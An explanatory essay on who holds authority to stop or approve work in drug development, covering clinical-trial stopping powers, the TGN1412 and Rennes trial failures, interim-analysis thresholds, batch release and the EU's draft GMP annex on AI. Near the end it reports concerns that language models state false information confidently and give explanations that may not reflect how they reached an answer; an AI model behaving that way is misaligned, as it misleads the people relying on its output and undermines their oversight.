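For a person weighing 60 kilograms, the starting dose would be about 48 milligrams. The calculation is correct, but the danger could not have shown up in the rats. The study director would have followed the approved protocol, and the quality assurance unit would have found nothing wrong. Companies normally also test a non-rodent species, which may expose the problem unless the same prediction guided the choice of that species.

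Animal tests have missed a severe danger without any AI involved. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers suffered organ failure after receiving the antibody TGN1412 at 1/500 of a dose that monkeys had tolerated.

A model that has already been used to screen compounds is a weak second check on those that remain. Suppose 20 of 100 compounds would harm the liver, and a model identifies and removes 16 of them. If the company then uses the same model to decide which of the remaining compounds need extra liver tests, the model will probably miss all four harmful ones. A different test that catches 80% of harmful compounds would find about three of the four, as long as it doesn't tend to miss the same ones.

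The exclusion makes sense for most decisions about targets and rankings. It is harder to defend when a discovery prediction influences the design of a safety study but never appears in the submission as evidence. A company could solve much of this problem by giving the study director a list of the predictions behind the study's design and the measurements supporting each one. In the rat example, the list would have included the prediction about how people break down the compound, and a toxicologist could have asked for a test in human liver cells before anyone chose the species.

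### The 2026 FDA and EMA principles

In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development. *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes them as high-level and notes that they are not formal industry guidance.

EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) lists ten principles, the first of which is that AI should follow ethical and human-centred values. Others include having a clear context of use, complying with existing standards, keeping data traceable and developing software soundly. The second and eighth are the most relevant to human oversight. Under the second, the amount of oversight should depend on the context of use and the model's risk, much as in the FDA's framework. Under the eighth, tests should evaluate the complete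 system, including how people and AI interact. A company that tests only its model and assumes that a doctor or toxicologist will catch the errors would not meet the eighth principle.

Other principles provide some of what a reviewer needs. Companies should involve experts in both AI and the field where it is used, monitor the system's performance on a schedule, and re-evaluate it periodically. They should also explain its performance and limitations to users and patients in plain language. For Drug A, this would mean telling participants that a model will be used to help decide whether they go home, and telling them how often it misses someone at risk.

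The principles may also apply earlier in development than the FDA's draft. TMF's *EMA and FDA set common principles for AI in medicine development* (2026), which reproduces EMA's announcement, says they cover early research through safety monitoring. The text of the principles is narrower. It concerns AI that generates or analyses evidence, and lists the non-clinical, clinical, manufacturing and post-marketing phases without mentioning discovery. A company could reasonably conclude that software for choosing drug targets is still outside their scope.

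None of the ten principles identifies a person who must approve an AI output or gives anyone the power to reject it. A sponsor that followed all of them in the Drug A trial would still have to decide whether the doctor on duty can keep a participant in hospital when the model recommends sending them home.

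## Who can stop a clinical trial

The investigator, the doctor in charge at one trial site, can keep a participant in hospital or take them off the drug, whatever a model recommends. That decision covers only one patient, but other people and bodies can stop the trial for everyone, and they work from different evidence. The table lists six powers to stop under US rules and ordinary trial practice. A data monitoring committee is a group of outside doctors and statisticians who examine the results during the trial.

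| Who | Trigger | Information they usually see | Time limit | Does it bind? | Who can restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Any reason, or none | Their own symptoms and what staff tell them | None | Yes, for that person | The participant, if the protocol allows it |
| Investigator | Harm or danger to a patient | Their own patients, without knowing who is on the drug | None fixed | Yes, for that patient | The investigator, within the protocol |
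| Ethics committee | Breach of its requirements, or unexpected serious harm | Reports from investigators and the sponsor | Must report a suspension promptly | Yes, for the research it oversees | The committee |
| Data monitoring committee | Interim results or a safety concern | Results for each treatment group | Set by its charter | No, it advises the sponsor | The sponsor, usually on the committee's advice |
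| Sponsor | Unreasonable and significant risk, among other reasons | Safety reports from every site, usually without the split by treatment | Five working days after deciding to stop for risk | Yes, for the whole trial | The sponsor, unless the FDA or an ethics committee has also stopped it |
| FDA | Unreasonable and significant risk, poor information or, in later phases, a deficient design | The sponsor's submissions, and data on other companies' drugs | Immediate, with written reasons within 30 days | Yes | Only the FDA |

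In a clinical trial, the people with the most information often have the least power to act on it. Suppose nine patients at nine hospitals develop liver injury. Each investigator sees one case and doesn't know whether the patient took the drug or a placebo. The data monitoring committee can see that eight of the nine took the drug, but it can only recommend stopping. The sponsor can stop the trial but usually learns of the pattern only from the committee. US rules require such a committee only for some emergency research in which patients cannot consent, though sponsors of large trials commonly appoint one.

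In the United States, the ethics committee, called an institutional review board, can suspend or end its approval of a trial under 21 CFR 56.113. FDA's *Mandatory IRB Reporting* explains that the board must give its reasons and promptly tell the investigator, the institution's officials and the FDA. Under a federal rule cited in the policy of Marywood University, in Pennsylvania, university officials may not approve research that the board has not approved. The same policy lets the provost suspend research in an urgent situation.

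*Review of ongoing investigations* (eCFR, 21 CFR 312.56) requires a sponsor that judges its drug to pose an unreasonable and significant risk to stop the affected studies as soon as possible, and within five working days of deciding that they should stop. The sponsor must also notify the FDA, the ethics committees and every investigator who has taken part. The five days run from the sponsor's decision rather than from the first sign of harm, so if staff spend three weeks debating whether a risk is unreasonable, that time does not count toward the limit. The sponsor does, however, have a separate duty to review safety evidence as it arrives.

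### How a clinical hold begins and ends

A clinical hold is an FDA order to delay a proposed study or suspend one in progress. Under 21 CFR 312.42, the agency can stop one study of a drug and let others continue. In a suspended study, no new participants may receive the drug. Patients already taking it should stop unless the FDA specifically permits them to continue for their own safety, since stopping some treatments suddenly can be dangerous.

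Before ordering a clinical hold, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It can then give the order by telephone. The order comes from, or on behalf of, the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug, so a named official is responsible for it. Comments the FDA makes without a hold order are only advice.

A sponsor that applies to begin human testing may normally start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. Once a hold is in place, however, the sponsor has to wait for the FDA's answer. The agency has 30 days to reply after the sponsor has responded to every problem, but the trial stays stopped even if the agency misses that deadline. The sponsor can ask the agency to reconsider, but can't proceed in the meantime.

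The FDA can also terminate a sponsor's permission to test a drug. It normally proposes this in writing and gives the sponsor 30 days to reply. If the danger is immediate and substantial, the head of the agency's drug or biologics centre can terminate permission at once, and the sponsor gets a hearing afterwards. A clinical hold, which is quick and reversible, needs only the approval of a less senior official, a division director.

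Under the European Union's 2014 Clinical Trials Regulation, national authorities hold the main power to suspend a trial, and they can also revoke its authorisation or require changes. Unless the matter is urgent, the authority first asks the sponsor or investigator for an opinion, due within seven days. Sponsors and investigators can take urgent safety measures immediately and report them within seven days. A sponsor that halts a trial for safety needs authorisation for a substantial modification before restarting it.

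The regulation gives ethics committees a part in authorising a trial but leaves suspension to the national authority. Britain had a similar division in 2006, while it was still in the EU. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) explains that British ethics committees could not suspend their approval of a drug trial. A worried committee could only write to the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which could suspend the trial.

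### Why repeated looks need stricter thresholds

A data monitoring committee has to decide whether a difference between the groups is real. Statisticians often express the strength of the evidence as

$$z = \frac{\text{difference between the groups}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

where the standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance. If the drug has no effect, $z$ goes beyond 1.96 in one direction or the other 5% of the time. A trial with a single analysis at the end can therefore use 1.96 as its threshold and accept a 5% risk of a false result.

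Each time a committee analyzes a trial's data, the overall risk of a false positive grows. If each analysis has a 5% risk on its own, five equally spaced analyses of a trial of a useless drug will produce at least one false positive about 14% of the time, almost three times the intended risk. Five separate trials would produce at least one $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%, of the time. The risk is lower within a single trial because each analysis includes the patients from the previous ones.

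The O'Brien-Fleming method brings the total back to 5% by demanding very strong evidence early on. For analysis number $k$ out of five, the threshold is

$$z_k = 2.04\sqrt{\frac{5}{k}}$$

Early results vary widely because they come from few patients. Multiplying $z$ by $\sqrt{k/5}$ puts each result on the scale of the complete trial, where the threshold is 2.04 at every analysis.

Suppose a trial enrolls 1,000 people, half on the drug and half on placebo, and analyses the results after every 200. One in five people on placebo dies. The last column gives the most deaths on the drug that would still cross the threshold for benefit.

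| Analysis | People in each group | Threshold for $z$ | Chance of crossing at a single look if the drug does nothing | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 3.23 | 0.13% | 40 | 17 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.63 | 0.84% | 60 | 36 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.28 | 2.3% | 80 | 55 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.04 | 4.1% | 100 | 75 |

At the first analysis, only a drug that had prevented every death would cross the stopping boundary. By the fourth, 25 fewer deaths would be enough. The four early analyses lower the limit at the final analysis only slightly, to 75 deaths on the drug from the 76 allowed in a trial with a single final analysis.

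These thresholds guide the committee but don't bind it. Suppose the first analysis shows 20 deaths on the drug and five on placebo. The value of $z$ is 3.2, far short of 4.56, but waiting for the second analysis would be hard to defend. A strict threshold for benefit protects future patients from a useless drug, but an equally strict threshold for harm would expose current patients to a dangerous drug for longer. Many trials therefore set a separate, looser threshold for harm. Stopping early for harm doesn't make it easier for a useless drug to gain approval.

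The calculation also covers only one outcome at a time. A committee may recommend stopping because of liver failures that nobody planned to count, or because another trial has already answered the question. It may recommend continuing after the trial crosses the threshold for benefit if recent deaths are missing from the database, or if the drug improves lung capacity but deaths are higher among patients taking it. A fixed rule could not anticipate all of this. But a threshold that the committee can overrule is a useful safeguard only if the committee records its reasons for overruling it.

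### Ten minutes between doses in London

First trials in people are too small for this kind of statistics. Their safety depends mainly on how many people receive a dose before anyone knows its effects, as the trial of the antibody TGN1412 showed on 13 March 2006 at Northwick Park Hospital in London. The research company Parexel ran the trial for its sponsor, TeGenero. Six healthy men received the antibody and two received a placebo.

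Staff gave the first dose at 08:00 and started dosing another volunteer every ten minutes until 09:10. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the intensive care doctors who later treated the six men who fell ill, describes the reaction. Five of them developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions, and all six had lower back pain within 95 minutes.

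At those speeds, the first volunteer could have complained of a headache at about 08:50 at the earliest. Four men had received the antibody by then, and the fifth was due to receive it just then. Someone who recognised the danger and stopped the trial immediately could have spared one man, perhaps two. If staff had waited two hours after the first dose, they would have seen the reaction before giving the antibody to anyone else.

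The blood tests could not have helped in time either. An outside laboratory analysed samples taken eight hours after the infusions, and the results were not available while the men were deteriorating. Their immune systems had released a flood of cytokines, proteins that immune cells use to signal. Their lungs and kidneys began to fail and their blood clotted abnormally. After 12 hours one man needed a ventilator, and four hours later doctors moved the other five to intensive care because they feared the same decline. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

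TeGenero had foreseen this type of reaction. An immunologist wrote to the ethics committee on the company's headed paper that the risk was low but that nobody could rule it out completely. According to the Royal Statistical Society working party, neither the committee nor the MHRA's medical assessor questioned the interval between dosing one volunteer and the next. The volunteers' information sheet said that staff would stagger the doses "for practical reasons".

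The MHRA suspended the trial the next day, after everyone had received their dose, and later found that Parexel had followed the approved protocol. The plan gave the people with authority to stop the trial no time to do so. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives this type of plan as an example of grounds for a clinical hold: everyone receives the dose at once, although the product has a high potential for an unpredictable acute reaction.

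### The morning after in Rennes

Ten years later, in a trial in Rennes, France, there were more than ten hours to make a decision. The French company Biotrial ran the trial for the Portuguese company Bial, which was testing BIA 10-2474. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. Government inspectors reconstructed the events in *Enquete sur des incidents graves* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016).

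Some volunteers who took 10 milligrams a day had headaches and disturbed vision. The symptoms were mild and temporary, and did not recur at 20 milligrams. Bial and Biotrial then raised the dose to 50 milligrams without measurements of how the drug had built up in the blood of the 20-milligram group. D'Autume and Duhamel accepted that the early symptoms did not require a halt, but thought they should have led to closer neurological monitoring.

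On the morning of Sunday 10 January 2016, the fifth day of dosing at 50 milligrams, one volunteer felt unwell. Doctors saw him several times, and the symptoms seemed to pass. At about 18:30 other volunteers told a member of staff about his condition. A doctor found alarming signs, and the volunteer reached the university hospital at 21:28. In its transfer letter, Biotrial mentioned a possible link with the drug.

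The next morning the clinic carried on as usual.

| Time on Monday 11 January | At the hospital | At Biotrial |
|---|---|---|
| 05:12 | The volunteer scores 14 on a 15-point scale of consciousness | |
| 07:30 | Staff call the neurology doctor back | |
| 07:55 | | The night doctor hands over to the doctor who will give the next dose |
| From 08:00 | | The other volunteers receive their sixth dose |
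| About 09:00 | | A doctor telephones the hospital for news |
| 09:56 | The volunteer scores 8 | |
| Late afternoon | | Biotrial suspends dosing |

Biotrial continued the trial without anyone weighing the risk and deciding to do so. Staff told the inspectors that they had expected the volunteer to come back, that the hospital had not called them, and that nobody had asked whether to continue. Biotrial had many written procedures, but the inspectors found none for this situation. The trial protocol allowed for suspending dose increases if at least half of a group had severe side effects. It had no threshold for a life-threatening reaction in one person, and no rule for stopping doses within a group.

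Biotrial contested the criticism, arguing that no specific rule obliged it to ask the hospital about the volunteer, that the hospital had a duty to inform it, and that at 08:00 nobody had established what was wrong. D'Autume and Duhamel rejected this because an investigator's first duty is to protect the participants. Their argument is persuasive, since not knowing why a volunteer was in hospital was a reason to delay the next dose. A telephone call an hour earlier would have revealed that his condition had been worrying all night.

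The volunteer died a few days later. Two others did not fully recover, according to a clinical report summarised by the limbic, a medical news site. One had lasting symptoms from the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, and the other had memory problems. Nobody can tell whether they would have recovered fully without the sixth dose, because they had already taken five.

The failure to ask also undermined the other volunteers' right to withdraw. The consent form included a promise to tell them of any significant new information. They had seen a man fall ill, and some had raised the alarm, but nobody told them how he was or asked whether they still wanted to take part. After the suspension, Biotrial did not give all of them repeated neurological examinations. It formally reported the reactions to the French regulator three days after dosing stopped. The inspectors called this a major failing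 but acknowledged that the rules were confusing, because they required reports "without delay" but also allowed up to 7 or 15 days.

The London trial lacked the safeguard of time between doses. Staff in Rennes had that time, but no instruction to find out what had happened before continuing. A simple rule would have been to withhold the next dose whenever a participant was in hospital, until a named doctor had spoken to the hospital and signed to continue. If someone had then forgotten to telephone, the dose would have been delayed.

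### Stopping related trials and starting them again

The death in Rennes also interrupted testing of a similar drug elsewhere. *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279* describes a trial of another FAAH blocker for social anxiety at sites in the United States, Canada and Australia. The trial stopped in January 2016, when the FDA put clinical studies of this class of drugs on hold, and resumed in December.

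BioCentury (2016) reported that the agency had concluded in August that BIA 10-2474 had a "unique toxicity" that did not extend to the other drugs. The hold on the anxiety trial therefore protected nobody from that toxicity, but it was still a reasonable decision in January, when nobody knew whether targeting the enzyme or the individual drug had caused the harm. A regulator with data on several drugs could answer that question much more easily than an investigator in Canada or a sponsor with one drug.

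### What European guidance changed

In response to the TGN1412 trial, a British government expert group recommended giving the first dose of a potentially high-risk drug to one person, then waiting long enough for reactions to appear before dosing anyone else, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The Royal Statistical Society's working party wanted every protocol to justify the interval between participants' doses and to state how long safety-related laboratory results take to become available.

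The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued its first guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007. *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* reports that David Jones of the MHRA linked the original guideline to TGN1412 and the revised version to the death in Rennes. The revision took effect on 1 February 2018. EMA's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017) lists criteria for stopping, continuous review of new safety data, and the handling of side effects under the rules for stopping or raising the dose. EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* has separate sections on precautions within and between groups; the Rennes protocol had no rules for stopping within a group. The French health ministry adopted all 19 of the inspectors' recommendations and demanded that Biotrial produce a plan to prevent a recurrence.

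Trials now often begin each group with sentinels, one or two people who receive the dose before the rest. In a first trial of a hormone-like drug, described in *A long-acting octreotide analog formed by conjugation with a peptide linker*, one sentinel received the drug and the other a placebo. The remaining six could follow only if 24 hours passed without a serious reaction attributed to the treatment or any severe side effect. The dose could be raised only after an independent committee approved at least 14 days of safety data from six people. In a trial of an antibiotic infusion, *Single-ascending and multiple-ascending dose study of the pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability*, the investigator and the sponsor themselves carried out a review of up to 48 hours after the sentinels were dosed.

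Committees do use their power to stop a trial group early. *Safety, pharmacokinetics, and antimalarial activity* describes a malaria drug trial in which two sentinel participants, who were dosed first, had several short-lived side effects at 2,100 milligrams. The safety committee decided not to enroll the group's other six participants. *Recombinant T-Cell Receptor Ligand (RTL) for Treatment of Multiple Sclerosis* describes an earlier trial that stopped its 200-milligram group after two of the three people on the drug reacted to the infusion. The monitoring board then permitted a 100-milligram group. That group stopped after its first patient had similar symptoms, so the second attempt exposed one person to the drug instead of three.

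Sentinels work best when a reaction is fast and affects almost everyone, as with TGN1412. If a drug harms one person in three, a single treated sentinel will be unharmed two times out of three. Sentinels can also miss delayed harm. In Rennes, the first symptoms came on day five, so a sentinel who started two days before the others would have shown no symptoms during the wait. If that sentinel had been the volunteer who died, the others would have been on their third dose when he fell ill. They could have avoided three of their six doses, but only if staff had reacted that evening.

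### Where AI could enter the running of a trial

Under US rules, a person or a committee must make the decisions that can stop a clinical trial. The FDA's division director is responsible for a clinical hold, the sponsor must judge whether a risk is unreasonable, and the ethics committee decides whether to withdraw its approval. A company can use AI to inform any of these decisions.

Recent practice is cautious. AI appears to play little part in running the phase III trial of rentosertib. In the FDA's Drug A example, the sponsor would have to justify using a model to decide which participants can go home.

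Some cancer trials already use a statistical model to recommend the next dose based on each patient's side effects. The investigators or a safety committee can choose a lower dose or stop the trial. An AI system could make the recommendations instead, and the same approval process would work if the committee sees the side effects as well as the recommended dose.

Monitoring is probably the easiest task to hand over to software. Software that compared side effects across all the groups in Rennes could have linked the headaches and disturbed vision at 10 milligrams to a drug that acts on the brain. It would have been less useful on the Monday morning, because the decisive information was in the hospital's records and nobody had asked for it, but it could still have blocked the next dose until someone asked.

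An alert can also reveal who is on the drug. If a program with access to the treatment codes flags headaches only in people taking the drug, investigators will soon work out that flagged patients are on it. They may then watch those patients more closely and record more of their symptoms, which biases the comparison. Alerts that use the codes should therefore go to the data monitoring committee, and investigators should receive alerts based on symptoms alone.

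Some trials change the odds of receiving each treatment as results come in. These changes also need sign-off, a requirement that is easier to overlook. If a trial enrolls 100 people a month and a model cuts one treatment's share from 50% to 2%, only two people a month receive that treatment. The model has effectively stopped it without a recommendation from the committee or a decision by the sponsor. A protocol can prevent this by setting a minimum share, such as 10%, and requiring the committee to review the results before the model goes below it.

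### What an autonomous laboratory could borrow

Stopping criteria set in advance are the easiest feature of clinical trials for autonomous laboratories to adopt. The operator of the chemistry robot RoboChem-Flex already had a rule to halt after five zero yields in a row. Laboratories could also borrow trials' statistical methods. An agent that compares two equally good catalysts after every plate, and declares a winner as soon as the difference passes the usual 5% significance threshold, will wrongly pick a winner about 25% of the time over 20 plates. Stricter early thresholds would prevent most of these errors with almost no extra work, since software can calculate them.

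The time limits would not transfer well to autonomous laboratories. Five working days usually span a full week, in which a robot running one experiment an hour could complete 168 experiments. A laboratory should block new experiments as soon as a criterion is met and deliberate afterwards. This is easier than in a trial, where stopping a treatment may itself harm a patient.

Independent oversight takes more time because it needs someone from outside the project. It is worthwhile where a campaign could injure someone or produce a dangerous organism, and where the team has a strong interest in the result. The members of a data monitoring committee don't run the trial, and in a well-run committee they have no stake in the drug. A laboratory could ask a chemist from another group to take that role for its riskiest campaigns. The operator's own judgement is enough for a routine search for a better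 dye.

Most laboratories have no treatment codes to hide, so the idea of unblinded data has little meaning there. They can still copy the committee's direct access to results that the people running the study haven't filtered. An outside reviewer of an autonomous laboratory would need the raw measurements, failed runs and sensor logs as well as the agent's summary. Unlike the committee, the reviewer should also be able to pause the equipment after seeing a dangerous pattern.

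Requiring a separate decision to restart could make the most difference. In the Toronto laboratory, someone has to release the emergency stop deliberately, but that person can be the researcher who wants the results. After a clinical hold, the sponsor has to correct the problem and wait for the FDA to lift the hold. A laboratory could apply a similar rule only after injuries, releases of hazardous material and breached safety limits. The control software would accept a restart only from a safety officer, who would first need a written account of the cause, evidence that the fix works and a check of any materials left in the equipment. An operator could still restart the system alone after a minor fault, such as a dropped vial.

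## Who can release or reject a batch of medicine

A finished batch of medicine stays in quarantine until someone approves its release, unlike a clinical trial, which continues unless someone stops it. The law determines who can approve the release.

### From the production line to the pharmacy

Suppose a factory makes 500,000 tablets in one batch. Operators follow a master production record, which specifies every ingredient, quantity, machine setting and check. As they work, they and the machines record the actual weights, times and temperatures in a batch record. A reviewer then compares the batch record with the master record.

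The factory's laboratory tests samples against the product's specification, a list of tests with the limits the results must meet. For a tablet, the list typically covers the drug's identity, the amount in each tablet, impurities and how quickly the tablet dissolves.

Any departure from the record or a procedure is a deviation. If a mixer ran for 14 minutes instead of 10, someone has to find out why, whether the extra mixing could have harmed the tablets, and whether the same fault affected other batches. This step needs the most judgement, because tablets can pass every test and still have a fault the tests don't measure.

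Someone with legal authority then reviews the records, results and investigations, and approves or rejects the batch. An approved batch goes on sale. The company destroys a rejected batch, or sometimes reprocesses it by an approved method and tests it again. Wrongly rejecting a batch wastes it and can contribute to a shortage, but wrongly releasing one is worse because patients may take the medicine before the company recalls it.

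### A named expert or a quality unit

In the European Union, Directive 2001/83/EC requires every medicine manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person, who has a relevant scientific degree and practical experience of testing medicines. The Qualified Person must certify in a register that each batch complies with GMP and with the product's marketing authorisation, the regulator's permission to sell it. The company cannot release a batch without that certification. A Qualified Person who neglects these duties can face disciplinary proceedings.

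Annex 16 of the EU's GMP guidelines, which covers certification, lets the Qualified Person rely on checks by trained staff and on the company's quality system instead of repeating the work, so one certificate may depend on a hundred other signatures. If software takes over one of those checks, the Qualified Person needs evidence that the software works, just as they need to know that a colleague is competent.

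Under US law (21 CFR 211.22), a quality control unit has the authority to approve or reject every batch, as well as the ingredients, containers and labels. The unit reviews production records to make sure that there were no errors, or that any errors were fully investigated.

| | EU Qualified Person | US quality control unit |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A named individual | A unit, whose written procedures determine who signs |
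| Required background | A degree and experience that the law specifies | Education, training and experience suited to the job |
| What the decision covers | Whether each batch complies with GMP and its marketing authorisation | Each batch, its materials, and the procedures and specifications behind it |
| After a deviation | May certify the batch if it meets its specifications and an investigation supports release | May approve the batch after a full investigation |

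The European arrangement makes it easier to identify who made a decision. The American rule explicitly gives the quality control unit power over procedures and specifications, which matters when AI helps write them. Under both systems, a production manager can't overrule a refusal to release a batch, even to meet a shipping deadline.

### Automating the tests but not the decision

Laboratories test very few tablets from each batch. The standard check that each tablet contains the right amount of drug starts with ten. If a blocked feeder spoiled 1% of the batch, ten tablets chosen at random would all be sound about 90% of the time.

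Real-time release testing replaces some or all of the final tests with measurements during production. For example, a probe can shine near-infrared light on the powder entering the tablet press, and a model can estimate the drug content from the reflected light. One reading every 30 seconds gives 600 readings in a five-hour run. A fault affecting 1% of the run would last three minutes and show up in about six readings. The software could divert the affected tablets automatically.

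Regulators must approve real-time release testing for each product, and the Qualified Person or quality unit still decides whether to release each batch. Under Annex 17 of the EU guidelines, a company can't use a pass in laboratory tests to override a failed real-time result. The rule is sensible because a fault may affect only part of the run, and a sample of ten good tablets would do little to rule that out.

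Automation changes what the person approving a batch has to check. All 600 readings come from one probe and one model, so they can all be wrong at once. If a supplier started delivering an ingredient with finer grains, the readings might show the correct dose in tablets that contained only 94% of it. The person approving the batch therefore needs to know about the change in the ingredient, when someone last compared the probe with a laboratory test, and how staff dealt with any alarms.

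### What draft Annex 22 covers

The EU has a draft GMP annex for AI, dated July 2025. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors working with EMA wrote it with PIC/S, an organisation of medicines inspectorates from many countries.

PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only models that have learned from data, stay fixed while in use, and are deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. Under the annex, companies should not use non-deterministic models, or models that keep learning during operation, in critical applications.

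Generative AI and large language models fall outside the draft annex, and "such models should not be used in critical GMP applications". Companies may use them for non-critical work, but qualified and trained staff must always be responsible for ensuring that the output suits its purpose. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that the draft does not mention agents. An agent built on a language model would still be excluded because it is generative.

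A deterministic model can be inaccurate. If it accepts an image of a cracked tablet, it will accept that image every time. But its test results stay meaningful because the model in the factory behaves like the one the company tested, and the rest of the draft depends on this.

### A camera that accepts or rejects tablets

Suppose the factory wants a vision model to inspect all 500,000 tablets in place of an older inspection system. Under the draft, a process expert must first approve a description of the tablets, their common and rare variations, and the defects the model should find. The expert also sets the acceptance criteria before testing starts. These must be at least as high as the old system's performance, so the factory needs to know how well that system works. Drapeau observes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human work they want to automate.

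The figures below are illustrative. The batch contains 1,000 defective tablets, including ten from another product that got into the machine by mistake.

| Defect | Tablets in the batch | Caught by the old system | Caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipped edge | 900 | 810 | 873 |
| Crack | 90 | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong product | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 892 | 960 |

The model catches 96% of defects, compared with 89% for the old system. But it lets through four tablets of the wrong drug, which could do far more harm than tablets with chipped edges. The draft calls for dividing the test data into subgroups, such as types and severities of defect, and allows different acceptance criteria for each. It doesn't explicitly require the model to match the old process in every subgroup, but a careful expert would, and the model in the table would fail that requirement.

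Each subgroup must also be large enough to give statistically reliable results. Detecting ten out of ten wrong tablets would prove little, and ruling out a miss rate above 1% would require detecting all of about 300. Mix-ups are rare, so the factory would have to create the test set by adding tablets of other products.

Under the draft, tablets used to train the model should not normally appear in the final test, and developers who train the model should never have had access to the test data. If a company is too small to separate these roles, someone who may have seen the test data can work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't. The draft also discourages using generative AI to produce test images, which companies might otherwise do to get images of 300 wrong tablets.

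A model can pass its test by relying on an irrelevant feature of the images. If someone photographed all the cracked tablets under one lamp, the model might have learned to recognise the lighting instead of the cracks. The draft therefore requires the system to record which features of an image contributed to each decision, for instance as a heat map, and a person to review these features before approving the test results.

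The system should also record the model's confidence in each result. The company should consider having the model mark a tablet "undecided" when confidence is very low, instead of accepting or rejecting it. Suppose the model would accept 2,000 tablets with low confidence, and these include 30 of the 40 defective tablets it misses. An inspector who spends five seconds on each of the 2,000 needs less than three hours. If the inspector catches 80% of the defects, 24 more defective tablets are removed and 16 remain in the batch. Inspecting all 500,000 tablets at the same speed would take 694 hours. This approach depends on the model reporting low confidence when it is wrong, and it may accept a wrong tablet with high confidence if the tablet closely resembles the right one.

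False rejections matter to the factory too. If the old system threw away 2% of good tablets and the model only 0.5%, the waste would fall from 9,980 tablets to 2,495. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), from IFPMA, the international federation of research-based drug companies, makes a similar argument for injectable drugs, where older inspection software often rejects good products. But a factory can also cut waste by making the model more lenient, so the people who set the threshold shouldn't also have to meet a production target.

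Once the system is running, staff must monitor its performance and check that the tablets still resemble those in the test. The draft gives a change in lighting as an example of what monitoring should detect. Such a fault is realistic, since a shifted light spoiled two measurements in the droplet experiment run by the agent Óptima. If the company changes the tablet's coating or installs a new camera, it must assess whether to retest the model and justify any decision not to.

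The camera rejects individual tablets, but a person still decides whether to release the batch. In this example, the model normally removes about 0.7% of tablets. If it removed 3% one day, the remaining tablets might all look fine, but the Qualified Person should find out what happened to the press before certifying them.

### When a person makes the final decision

A company can also have a model advise an operator who makes the decision. The draft then allows less testing of the model, but the company must define the operator's responsibility, monitor their training and performance as in any other manual process, and keep records of the reviews. Depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the company tested the model, the operator may have to review or test every output.

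Accepting a less tested model because a person will check its output is risky, since there is evidence that reviewers become less attentive. The draft requires the operator's "consistent performance" to be monitored but doesn't specify how to measure it. It would be useful to measure the share of errors the operator catches, because an operator who approves everything is consistent but catches none.

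Reviewers can miss a pattern even when they check every output carefully. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company used an AI tool to classify deviations by risk, and its quality team approved each classification. A periodic review then found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low risk, although some should have been high.

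The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. It gave lower ratings to reports that lacked familiar words such as "sterile". Each rating looked plausible by itself, and the error became obvious only when reviewers compared several months of results from different sites. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data wasn't used to train it. A wrong rating could affect batch release, because a deviation that looks minor may get only a brief investigation.

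The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) objected that reviewing every output could discourage companies from using machine learning. It proposed automated monitoring that sends unusual results to experts. This would save time. It might have caught the packaging site's ratings if someone had programmed it to compare sites, but probably not if it checked only for unusual individual ratings.

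### The dispute over generative AI

ISPE objects more broadly that the draft divides uses into critical and non-critical, although risk comes in degrees. It points out that existing international guidance sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality, and that the draft does not define "direct" impact. Companies might therefore treat too many uses as critical. ISPE wants companies to be allowed to use generative and continuously learning models even in critical applications, if they evaluate the models rigorously and justify the use.

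IFPMA also considers the draft too restrictive and worries that other countries will adopt it through PIC/S. It argues that regulators may hold software to a higher standard than the people it replaces, and that a fair comparison requires measuring human performance too. This is a good argument for testing both on the same cases. But a model installed in ten factories can repeat the same mistake in all of them, while a person's mistake usually affects one batch at a time.

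The drafters' reasons for the exclusion appear in a summary of a December 2025 talk by Ib Alstrup, a Danish medicines inspector who helped lead the drafting. According to McGhee (2026), in *Innovation and Regulation*, language models can state false information confidently, and their training encourages them to answer even when they lack the information. Alstrup set out three options: keep the exclusion, allow the models with human review, or allow them with technical safeguards. Human review has the same problem of declining attention. The summary is not an official position.

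Drapeau adds that several of the draft's controls don't work well for language models. A company can't show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. A model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it produced the answer. The probability a model assigns to its words doesn't measure whether they are true, so an "undecided" threshold may not catch a false statement. If the company rents the model, the supplier may change it without the company knowing.

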